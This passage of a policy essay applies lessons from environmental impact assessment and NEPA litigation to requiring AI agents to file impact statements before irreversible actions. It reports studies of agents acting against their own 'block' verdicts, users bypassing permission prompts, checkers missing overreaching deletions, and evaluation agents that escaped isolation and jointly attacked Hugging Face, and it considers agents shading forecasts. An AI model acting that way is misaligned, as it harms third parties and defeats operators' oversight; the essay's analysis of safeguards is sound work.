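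The effect on decisions was much smaller. In 35% of cases, the planning officer said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. But officers thought only one decision (3%) would have gone the other way without the assessment. In 47% of cases, they thought it had made no difference. In the remaining half, they thought the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, for example by supplying information for the conditions attached to the permission.

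Better statements do not seem to produce more changes to projects. *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (Barker and Wood, 1999) found that the share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–1991 to 71% in 1994–1996, but found no trend in the number or significance of project changes over the same period. If officials had been reading the reports closely and acting on them, better reports would probably have had more effect. The result is easier to explain if most of the benefit comes from doing the study at all.

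More recent American figures suggest that the later stages of the process have more influence. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 cases and credited public comments in 69 of them. They changed their plans for limiting harm in 45 cases and credited comments in all of them. They chose a new preferred alternative less often. The study's summary gives the rate as 11% in one place and 21 of 104 cases (20%) in another, but on either figure agencies usually kept the option they had started with. Agencies also have a reason to credit the public, because it makes their consultations look worthwhile.

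### Why assessments come too late

Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities*, reviewed case studies from many countries and concluded that assessment had achieved far less than its supporters hoped. Sponsors often start the study after they have chosen the type of project, its size and its site, which they call the "integration problem". As a result, the most common benefit is a list of measures to reduce the damage, such as scaling down part of the design or restoring habitat afterwards.

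Sponsors have good reason to delay a careful study, since it is expensive and the money is wasted if the project never wins funding or approval. They wait until both look likely, but by then their engineers and managers are attached to the plan. Ortolano and Shepherd found that sponsors took assessment seriously where there was a "control mechanism", such as an environmental agency or a court that could block a project with an inadequate study.

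Some organisations did change. In the late 1970s, the environmental unit at Hydro-Québec, a Canadian power company, wrote statements for dams that its engineers had already planned. The company's large projects met strong resistance in the 1980s, and by the early 1990s it had a vice-president for the environment and ran its assessments alongside the rest of its planning. The US Army Corps of Engineers hired several hundred environmental specialists in the 1970s, mostly to write statements. Some of them learned how to persuade the engineers, or how to block a bad proposal through office politics.

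These findings fit Gerrard's account, though Ortolano and Shepherd are more pessimistic. In both accounts, officials rarely reject a project because of its statement, and a statement brings a large benefit only if somebody starts the study while the design can still change. The accounts differ on how often studies start that early.

### The project that nobody proposed

The most valuable effects of impact assessment leave no record, so it is hard to tell whether statements change what is done. A planner who moves a road in the first week does not write a report on the road she would otherwise have built. A company that drops a damaging scheme because it expects a bad assessment never files one. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective system deters such schemes, but add that nobody could measure the effect accurately.

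Researchers therefore rely heavily on asking people, and their answers vary with the question asked. Cashmore and colleagues report an international survey with 324 responses, just over half of them from members of the profession's own association. Of all respondents, 70% said assessment always or often led to better-informed decisions, but only 18% said it always or often avoided irreversible changes. The second figure is more relevant to a rule for AI agents, since irreversible actions are the main reason for having such a rule.

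Hydro-Québec faced public opposition at the same time as new assessment requirements, so we can't tell from its reorganisation what the requirements would have achieved alone.

An operator can give copies of the same agent the same task in a test environment, require a statement from half of them, and see whether the two groups act differently. Environmental researchers cannot make an equivalent comparison, but several teams have run similar experiments with AI agents.

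### Whether a forecast changes an agent's plan

Both of Gerrard's effects could in principle occur with an agent. An agent that must list everyone affected by a deletion might check the ownership register, find that ten of the 40 volumes it planned to delete belong to the finance department (the equivalent of finding the wetland), and leave them out. An agent also has less reason than a dam builder to defend its first plan, since it can write another in seconds.

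The second effect depends on the trigger. Suppose the agent first copies the 40 volumes, and the copies prevent 97% of the expected loss of $4,000. The remaining $120 is below the $150 threshold, so the agent need not file, and the company is safer than if the agent had filed and gone ahead without copies. But the agent must know about the threshold to respond this way, and knowing about it would also make shading easier. The operator can therefore limit what it tells agents to the parts of the trigger that software verifies, such as whether copies exist.

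It is less certain whether agents respond like this. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent sees a forecast of what its planned action will do. By default, a copy of the same model wrote the forecast. In one condition, the forecast was only advice, and the agent could keep or change its plan. In another, a forecast of harm blocked the action, and the agent had to propose a new one. The scores below, out of 100, show how well four models followed safety rules in a set of digital office tasks.

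| Model | No forecast | Forecast as advice | Forecast can block the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice alone made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Agents that consulted a forecast changed their action about 90% of the time, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a safety improvement in at most 20% of the cases they counted for any model. An operator who measured only how often statements led to revisions would therefore have greatly overestimated the rule's success.

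The power to block raised all four scores in the office tasks, much as one would expect from Ortolano and Shepherd's control mechanisms. Blocking also took about six times as much text processing as running without a forecast, and three of the four models completed fewer tasks. In a second set of tests on simulated household chores, blocking increased the share of tasks that Gemini finished safely from 20% to 33% but reduced it for the other three models.

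Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the forecasts in five ways and found that some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and choose again, whatever the forecast contains. An operator can easily test this by sending some plans back without a forecast.

A model can even reach the right verdict and not follow it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models workplace scenarios in which an action was possible but against policy. The models sometimes judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing what to do next. To find out why, Chen and colleagues altered the models' internal activity. Changes that pushed the verdict strongly towards "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice of action as changes aimed directly at that choice.

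One result from Chen and colleagues is more encouraging for written statements. In the Mistral model, changing the internal activity had almost no effect on the later choice when the written verdict stayed the same, but shifted the choice strongly when the verdict also flipped between "allow" and "block". In that model at least, the written verdict affected the action. All three models were fairly small, and the researchers measured preferences among possible actions, not damage in a working system.

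An agent may also need an explicit option to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested an instruction telling agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences for any available action, or did not know enough to judge. The agents could first take safe steps to gather information. The paper reports that selective quitting improved safety. A statement form could likewise list "stop and ask" among the alternatives, so that an agent that forecasts serious harm does not have to proceed.

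### Checks that send a plan back

A separate checker can give the agent more specific reasons to revise. *Think Before You Act* (2026), published in October, describes a system that intercepts an agent's proposal before it changes a record or gives up on a customer. It uses two kinds of check:

- **Code.** A program compares the proposal with facts in the records, such as dates, amounts and counts.
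- **A judge.** A separate model answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, and gives a probability for each answer.

If either check finds a problem, the system discards the proposal and tells the agent what was wrong. An agent can revise a change to a record up to twice, and then the system carries out its next proposal without checking it. Like NEPA, the system makes the proponent reconsider but does not ultimately forbid anything.

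The experiment covered eleven agents, though not all took every test. In a simulated telecoms help desk, all eight agents tested improved. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 40% to 81%. In simulated airline bookings, four of six agents solved more tasks in all three attempts and two solved fewer. In a test of general tool use, all nine agents became more consistent, but the number of tasks solved in at least one attempt fell for five of them.

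The telecoms gains are less relevant to impact statements than they look, because the main fault in that test was giving up too early. The checker mostly had to tell agents which troubleshooting steps they had skipped. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer. The airline test, in which agents book, change and cancel flights, is closer to the deletion of a storage volume. For GPT-4.1, a single attempt at each airline task gave these results:

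| Check before each change to a record | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Send every change back once, without examining it | 50% |
| Judge's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and judge | 72% |

There were only 50 tasks, so the four-point difference between the last two rows is about two tasks. Even so, most of the improvement came from code that looked things up, which supports giving software every field of a statement that it can verify. Merely asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider did not improve its results. But another agent, gpt-oss-120b, gained as much from an empty request to reconsider as from the full system. That agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they corrupted their forecasts, and it means an operator has to test each agent separately.

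The checks also missed many incorrect actions. In a separate set of 101, 42 broke none of the rules in the judge's questions, because those rules came from company policy and not from what the customer wanted. An agent could likewise follow every deletion rule and still delete the wrong team's files.

### What people do with permission prompts

Many operators rely on a person to catch what the agent and the software miss. By default, Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

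A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same high approval rate. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those approves 97%, and so does one who refuses 3% at random. The second reviewer stops almost none of the harm. If ten of 1,000 requests were dangerous commands, she would have only about a one-in-four chance of stopping at least one.

Telling these apart requires planting a bad request, which Anthropic did. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a programming task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

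The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less vigilant. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, a safeguard that stops one dangerous command in seven under these conditions seems too weak to be the main protection for a company's data.

Users had already found ways around the prompts, in effect giving themselves a categorical exclusion for every action. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions that in practice allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

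The automatic check, a second model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. It works less well on real mistakes, which are subtler. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not mentioned overwriting its history.

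When the check blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An agent's statement could also mislead its reviewer. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. The checker performed worse when Anthropic let it read both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, but the test did not separate their effects, so the explanations may not be the cause. A cautious operator would have the reviewer judge the action and the facts that software has verified before reading the agent's reasons.

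### Fewer and more specific requests

A good trigger can remove most of the prompts, which would help with fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If the operator had sent fewer of the same prompts, most of the harm would still have got through.

What users are asked to approve may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, covers the whole task and describes it in terms the user cares about. The comparison isn't a clean test, since people may reject a plan because they dislike its style, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. But it does show that the same users are willing to refuse an agent when it gives them something they can judge.

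For the storage volumes, an ordinary prompt would show a delete command with 40 identifiers and ask whether to allow it. Few people could give a useful answer. A request based on the statement could instead read: "Ten of these volumes belong to finance. In past jobs, 15% of such volumes were still in use. Delete them, copy them first for $50, or ask the owner?" This gives the reviewer a fact to check and a cheap alternative, and she must choose among three actions instead of clicking "approve". The other 30 volumes can go into a separate request, so she does not have to accept or refuse the whole batch.

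The request should also go to someone who knows the answer. The engineer who started the clean-up may not know what finance keeps in its archive, however carefully he reads the request. The archive's owner could answer in a few seconds. The owner would also see far fewer requests than the engineer, so each one would be less routine.

No published experiment compares a full impact statement with an ordinary prompt, but Anthropic's method would work for this too. An operator could plant the same dangerous action in both formats and show each to a different group of reviewers. If 14% of reviewers refused the action with the ordinary prompt and 30% with the statement, about 100 people in each group would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operator should also plant a harmless action, because a format that makes reviewers refuse everything would score well on the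 dangerous one.

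## Lawsuits and penalties

An operator can run tests like these if it wants to know whether its reviewers pay attention. Federal agencies have less choice about the quality of their impact statements, because opponents have been suing agencies over them for more than fifty years.

### How courts came to enforce NEPA

NEPA does not mention lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, note that nobody in Congress raised court review of environmental studies while debating the law. Judges settled the matter in 1971, when the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Atomic Energy Commission's NEPA rules in a case brought by environmental groups. The court wrote that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". Under the ruling, judges would look closely at whether an agency had followed the procedure, but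 would not replace its decision with their own.

In the same year, a federal court in Arkansas stopped construction of the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers had not assessed the alternatives well enough. By March 1973, just over three years after NEPA took effect, opponents had filed 363 suits and courts had issued 51 injunctions to stop projects.

A successful plaintiff usually gets more study of the project's environmental effects. Until December 2026, courts ordinarily cancelled the approval, as Hite (2025) explains in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. They could also leave the approval in force while the agency corrected its work or, less commonly, issue an injunction. In each case the agency could write a better statement and approve the same project again. Bookbinder observes that judges expect this and have become reluctant to cancel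 permits, since doing so often only delays an inevitable approval. Three of the 2025 appeals that Danko and colleagues reviewed concerned the remedy, and in all three the courts left the agency's action in place.

### Why the threat of a suit makes statements longer

According to Bennon and Wilson, judges defer to an agency on the subjects it has studied but much less on subjects it has left out. Opponents therefore look for an effect or alternative that the agency missed, and the agency tries to cover everything beforehand, a practice known among practitioners as "litigation proofing".

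In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long. By 2019 the average final statement was 669 pages long, excluding appendices. Fear of lawsuits may be one cause, but environmental science and the number of related laws have also grown. Still, an early study of Army Corps projects found that staff put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into the rest. The extra effort is wasteful if the controversy isn't about the harm a project would do.

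Extra work on an impact statement may well protect an agency from lawsuits. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019) found that opponents were less likely to challenge statements that had taken longer to prepare. It is hard to tell whether thoroughness discouraged the suits or the agencies had used the time to settle disputes.

An operator could create the same pressure by punishing its agents for every effect they fail to mention. It can avoid this by listing the effects that a statement must cover for each type of action and penalizing agents only for leaving out effects on that list. The list would miss some unusual harms, so the operator would have to add to it after incidents.

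### How often agencies end up in court

Estimates of how often NEPA leads to a lawsuit differ by a factor of more than 100. Ruple and Race found that opponents challenged one in 450 NEPA decisions, while Bennon and Wilson found suits against 28% of large projects. People in this debate also often cite a figure from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, but it measures how often agencies win the suits.

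| Study | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | Decisions that opponents challenged in court, 2001–2013 | All NEPA decisions, including exclusions | 1 in 450 |
| Bennon and Wilson | Projects that faced a suit before construction | 355 energy and transport projects with full statements, 2010–2018 | 28% |
| Breakthrough Institute | Appeals that the agency won, 2013–2022 | 387 appeals | About 80% |

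The first two figures can both be right. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts Ruple and Race's data but objects that exclusions, which hardly anyone challenges, also inflate the total number of decisions here. Exclusions make up 95% of reviews. If none of them led to a suit, a rate of one in 450 for all decisions would be about one in 22 for the other 5%.

Figures from Adelman and Glicksman, in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, bring the two estimates closer. They found that opponents filed fewer than 100 NEPA suits a year, about half of them over full statements, while agencies completed fewer than 200 full statements a year. That is very roughly one suit for every four statements, though one statement can attract several suits. In Bennon and Wilson's sample, 89% of the suits included a NEPA claim, so about 25% of the projects faced a NEPA claim.

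Adelman and Glicksman nevertheless conclude that NEPA litigation is not out of control, because full statements are such a small part of what agencies do. A developer planning a pipeline will care more about the litigation rate for pipelines, which was 50% in Bennon and Wilson's data. Bennon and Wilson also found suits against nearly two-thirds of solar projects and 38% of wind projects, while a 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, found suits against nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. Because the two studies differ so much, the rates for single technologies are clearly less reliable than the overall rate.

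An operator can mislead itself in the same way. If its agents take 10,000 actions a day and 20 lead to complaints, the complaint rate is 0.2%. But if all 20 concern the 100 actions that required a statement, the rate for those actions is 20%.

### What a high win rate means

The Breakthrough Institute concluded from its figures that NEPA suits mostly cause delay. Agencies won about 80% of the appeals, and on average 4.2 years passed between the publication of a study and the end of the appeal. Campaign groups and other non-profits brought 72% of the cases.

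Eric Biber, a specialist in environmental law, disputed this reading in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. The Institute's data covered only appeals, so it left out cases that ended or settled in the trial court. Those cases probably took less time, which would make the 4.2-year average too high for lawsuits in general. The Institute also had no count of the projects open to challenge, so it could not show that suits had become more common relative to projects.

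Biber's main objection is that win rates are a poor measure of the merit of lawsuits, because both sides choose which cases to fight. Suppose opponents file 100 suits, 50 of them justified. If agencies settle 40 of the justified suits, lose the other ten and win the 50 unjustified ones, they will win 83% of the judgments even though half of the suits were justified.

He also pointed out that the government tends to do well in court under any statute. Ruple and Race found that agencies win NEPA cases only slightly more often than the government wins other civil cases, so NEPA suits do not look unusually weak by that standard.

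Work can continue during a suit unless a court stops it, so not all of the 4.2 years is delay. Resources for the Future found that challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. Some of that 15-month gap may exist because projects that attract lawsuits are harder to build.

The Breakthrough Institute later added trial court decisions to its data. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact*, Biber called this an improvement but noted that the new report still covered only projects that someone had challenged. Some unchallenged projects may have been better designed because the agency feared a suit. He recommended choosing one kind of project, such as transmission lines, and following every proposal from start to finish. For an AI agent, the operator's log already lists every proposed action.

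### The Utah railway ruling

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to examine impact statements less strictly. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah that would connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages for it.

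Even a statement of that length did not satisfy the appeals court in Washington. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the court wanted a fuller study of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The court cancelled both the statement and the approval.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and how detailed it is. An agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review.

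SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote a separate opinion on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board did not have to study the effects of what other companies might do with the oil, because it had no power to reject the railway over those effects. This test is more useful for AI agents because it ties the duty to forecast an effect to the power to prevent it. If one of a company's agents will delete the originals and a second will then delete the backups, the company can stop either agent, so the first agent's statement should cover both deletions.

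Danko and colleagues counted 32 appeals decisions on NEPA in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. In the remaining case, the judges did not rule on NEPA. Excluding that case, the agencies' success rate was 71%, or 81% if each mixed result counts as half a win.

Thirteen of the decisions came after the railway ruling. Danko and colleagues count ten of them as wins for the agency, one as mixed and none as a loss. They give no result for another, and the last is the case without a NEPA ruling. Agencies had won about 60% of the earlier decisions that year. One would expect them to win more often after the ruling, but with so few cases the increase could be partly luck.

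### What Congress has changed

Congress had several permitting bills before it in 2026. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is now law. It builds on bills the House had already passed, including the SPEED Act, according to ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026). The Senate passed the Act 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House accepted the Senate's text on 1 December.

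Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years. They must allege direct harm. For comment periods after the signing, they must also have raised the same issue in public comments. Cases go straight to the federal appeals court for the region.

The Act also limits what a plaintiff can win. A court that finds a study inadequate can only send it back to the agency, and the project may continue in the meantime. A judge cannot halt a project at the start of a case solely because a NEPA violation is likely.

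ClearPath Action supports the Act because it prevents years of lawsuits from stopping projects that agencies have already approved. Bookbinder, writing about the October version, thought 150 days was ample time to sue but called the limit on remedies fatal. If a bad study can't endanger the project, an agency has every reason to do as little as possible.

*The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators from a group of environmental law scholars, made a similar objection under the heading "No Remedy for a Proven Violation". *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) argued that without real remedies, NEPA would be almost impossible to enforce against agencies acting in bad faith.

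Both sides could be right about the effects, since agencies that no longer fear losing a permit have less reason to pad their statements and less reason to make them accurate. It is less certain that cases will end sooner. Lawyers cautioned in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* that sending more cases directly to appeals courts does not guarantee faster results.

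The rules may also change again. Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better package once they control Congress in 2027. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposed the Act, is already calling on the next Congress to amend it.

### Who could enforce an agent's statement

More study does little once a dam is half built, and it can't restore a deleted storage volume. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, they would take 1.5 million in the 150 days that NEPA plaintiffs now have to file suit. A safeguard has to stop a harmful deletion before it runs, and only software is fast enough to do that routinely.

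The storage service could refuse any delete command that lacks the number of an approved, unexpired statement listing the volume to be deleted. This check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require anyone to prove harm, but it can't establish that the agent reported its 2% figure honestly. The other methods work after the agent has acted, when people have more information but less chance to prevent harm.

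| Method | Who acts | When | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | The operator's software | Before the action | Prevents the harm | Cannot judge whether a forecast is honest |
| Contract | A customer or supplier | Days or weeks later | Can fix the payment in advance | Does not protect strangers |
| Insurance | The insurer | When it sets the price and when it pays | Makes a poor record expensive | The operator may take more risks once it has cover |
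| Regulator's fine | A public authority | Months or years later | Can protect people who have no contract | The authority has to find the violation |
| Private suit | An injured person | Months or years later | Can compensate the victim | Costs too much for small losses |

Private suits would probably do much less to enforce impact statements for agents than they have done to enforce NEPA. Environmental groups can sue because agencies publish their statements and invite comments. A company's agents would file privately, and a statement that expires after 24 hours leaves no time for public comment. A customer who lost data might never learn that an agent deleted it. Even if she did, hiring a lawyer to recover $5,000 would rarely be worth it.

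A contract can avoid much of that cost. The operator could promise its customers $500 for every irreversible action an agent takes on their data without an approved statement, whether or not the action does any damage. The customer would then need to show only that the agent took such an action without one. But the finance team in the storage example has no contract with the team that runs the agent, so the company would need an internal charge instead.

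An insurer has its own money at stake and can compare many operators. Suppose agents at one company cause two $5,000 losses per 1,000 irreversible actions, and agents at another cause ten. To cover these losses, the insurer has to charge the first company at least $10 an action and the second at least $50. It could also refuse to cover losses from any action taken without an impact statement.

The insurer can keep the operator careful by making it pay the first part of each loss. Faults shared by many operators are harder to manage. If hundreds of insured companies use the same model, one bad update could lead all of them to file claims in the same week.

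A regulator is most useful when the people harmed have no relationship with the operator. Its fines deter little if it rarely detects violations. It is much easier to prove that a statement is missing than that it is slanted, so a regulator with limited staff would do best to pursue missing statements first.

### The statement as evidence

Once an agent has filed a statement, the operator has a dated record of what somebody could foresee. That record matters in a negligence suit, where the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care against harm that it should have expected. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

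Courts seldom apply Hand's test as arithmetic, but an agent's statement would supply all the figures. In the storage example, copying the volumes costs $200, and deleting them without copies has an expected loss of $4,000. If the copies would prevent 97% of that loss, an operator that skipped them saved $200 by accepting $3,880 of expected damage to other people. The statement would be strong evidence for a customer who sued over lost data.

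The operator's lawyers may therefore prefer a phrase like "some data loss is possible" to a numerical estimate. They may also suggest raising the filing threshold so that agents file less often, or approving statements automatically so that no employee reads the forecast. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's unread forecast as something its operator knew. A company could try to exploit that uncertainty by removing the human reviewer, in which case a rule meant to improve oversight would reduce it.

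A vague statement protects the operator only partly, because a court can also ask what the operator should have foreseen. An operator that never estimated an obvious risk may look worse than one that estimated it and took precautions. A precise statement can also help the defence. If the operator had made the copies and a fault then destroyed both sets, the statement would show that the operator had identified the danger and spent money to reduce it.

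Agencies under NEPA have faced the opposite pressure. They lost cases when they left out a risk, so they had reason to mention every risk they could think of. An operator that faces both kinds of claim has reason to mention every risk without committing to a figure for any of them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A dispute about what a company should have foreseen is already before a court. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

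METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings do not settle whether OpenAI should have expected the agents to act this way.

Suppose a developer in a similar case had required statements, and one agent had forecast a 1% chance of reaching an outside system. If a reviewer had read the forecast and let the evaluation continue unchanged, the state could use it to show that the developer knew of the risk. If every statement had predicted "no external effects", the developer could argue that it had no warning, and the state would have to prove that the developer should have known of the risk anyway. The honest forecast would therefore have been far more damaging to the developer in court,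 even though it would have been far more useful for preventing the attack.

A company's response to one incident can also affect whether a later one counts as foreseeable. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". If its agents attacked another company in a similar way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the attack.

California and New York also require large developers to report serious incidents, but these duties begin after the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

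An incident report can help other companies avoid the same failure, but alone it shows only what happened. An investigator who also had the agent's earlier impact statement could tell whether the agent had missed the danger or the reviewer had accepted it. A missed danger calls for better forecasts, while an accepted one calls for a different reviewer or a lower limit on acceptable risk.

### A safe harbour for candid statements

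Lawmakers could encourage honest forecasts by limiting how plaintiffs and regulators may use them. American federal courts already generally bar plaintiffs from using a company's repair of a hazard after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, partly to encourage such repairs. A safe harbour for impact statements would extend that reasoning to warnings written before an accident.

If disclosure alone were a full defence, an operator could escape liability by filling in a form. The company in the storage example could predict a $4,000 loss, decline to spend $200 on copies and leave the owners of the data to bear the damage. The new limits on NEPA suits are similar, because a project keeps its approval whatever a court finds wrong with the statement. If Bookbinder is right that agencies will respond by doing as little as possible, a full safe harbour for agents would probably have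 the same effect, though evidence on NEPA will take years to arrive.

A narrower rule could protect candour and still compensate victims. The operator would always pay for the actual loss, $5,000 for each live volume, but a court could not use an honest forecast to justify punitive damages or a regulator's fine. The operator would lose this protection if the agent had omitted a risk that its own records showed, or if the operator had ignored a precaution that cost less than the damage it would prevent. A court would have to read the statement to apply these exceptions, so the rule could not make the statement secret.

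Compensating victims regardless of fault may discourage an operator from useful actions that carry a small, unavoidable risk, and it doesn't help victims who can't show that an agent caused their loss. But it would leave less reason to write vague forecasts, because the operator would owe the same $5,000 whether the agent had written "2%" or "some risk".

Any legal protection for disclosed risks would also give operators a reason to disclose too many. Their agents would soon list hundreds, as federal agencies did to protect themselves from NEPA suits. The safe harbour should therefore cover only risks that the agent states with a probability and a cost, so that each warning is a forecast that someone can check against what happens.

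## Checking what was done against what was declared

A checkable forecast is useful only if someone checks it. In environmental practice, follow-up means comparing a project's real effects with the predicted ones after approval. Noble and Storey (2004), in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*, conclude from earlier research that few projects receive any follow-up and that much of what exists is poor. An international working group of national audit offices surveyed its members for a 2016 paper, *Environmental impact assessment*. Auditors in both developed and developing countries said they lacked systems for monitoring, follow-up and reporting.

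### Why follow-up is rare

One reason is that the law may leave follow-up optional. Canada's 1992 assessment act required the responsible authority to consider whether a follow-up programme was "appropriate" and to design one if it was. An authority could therefore comply by deciding against one.

Even when someone does go back to check predictions against outcomes, the data needed are often missing. Noble and Storey describe a 1997 audit of the Hibernia oil platform, off Newfoundland, which began with 143 predictions about jobs, housing and other social effects. Only 78 were specific and relevant enough to test. By the time construction started, the developers had moved much of the work to a new site, and updated plans brought that number to 86. Nobody had collected monitoring data for 67 of these, and the data for another 11 were inadequate, so only eight could be checked.

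Follow-up also needs a baseline, a measurement of conditions before the project begins. The company behind the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan had about 7,000 samples of air, water, plants and fish from two decades of monitoring. But the procedure for testing fish had changed three times between 1982 and 1986, and quality problems had made the data from 1989 and 1990 unusable. In 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots set up in 1979. A government panel concluded that the monitoring programme did not meet professional standards.

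The mine's owner was also checking itself. Careful monitoring may show that a company's forecast was wrong or that it must pay for repairs, so the company has little reason to do more than its permit requires. Independent auditors can correct this only if someone has kept records.

### Missing bat boxes on English housing estates

Inspectors can also visit a finished project and count how many of the promised features are there. Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024), in *Lost Nature*, did this at 42 new housing estates in England containing 5,935 houses. Planning permission legally required the developers to provide features for wildlife, such as trees, hedges and nesting boxes. Between June and August 2024, the researchers walked every street and public space and compared what they found with the approved plans.

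The researchers found 53% of the promised features. The rate was 61% for trees, 52% for hedges, 41% for areas of wildflower grassland and about 25% for bat and bird boxes. They found none of the 12 promised insect boxes. Trees made up about three-quarters of everything the researchers counted, and without them the overall rate was 34%.

The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned the study, and the researchers chose estates with good online records and some wildlife features to look for, rather than a random sample. The national rate could therefore be different, though large and small developers performed about equally badly. The count also recorded whether features were present, not their ecological value. The bird boxes on one estate were upside down, and an estate with an undemanding plan could score well by delivering very little.

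Councils can enforce these conditions but seldom discover a breach. Chapman and colleagues explain that most enforcement teams can only respond to complaints, and that few of their staff can recognise the wrong seed mix. Nobody is likely to complain about a missing bat box. Maidstone, in Kent, hired an officer to inspect landscaping, and after two years he was starting his first prosecutions.

Some of the promises may never have reached the people who had to keep them. Many bat and bird boxes are built into the walls of houses but often appear on different plans from those used for construction, so the bricklayers probably did not know about them. An agent could fail in the same way if a reviewer approved a deletion on condition that copies existed but the agent kept working from its original instructions. The operator can prevent this by putting the condition into the permission, so that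 the storage service blocks the deletion of any volume without a tested copy.

### Checks before, during and after

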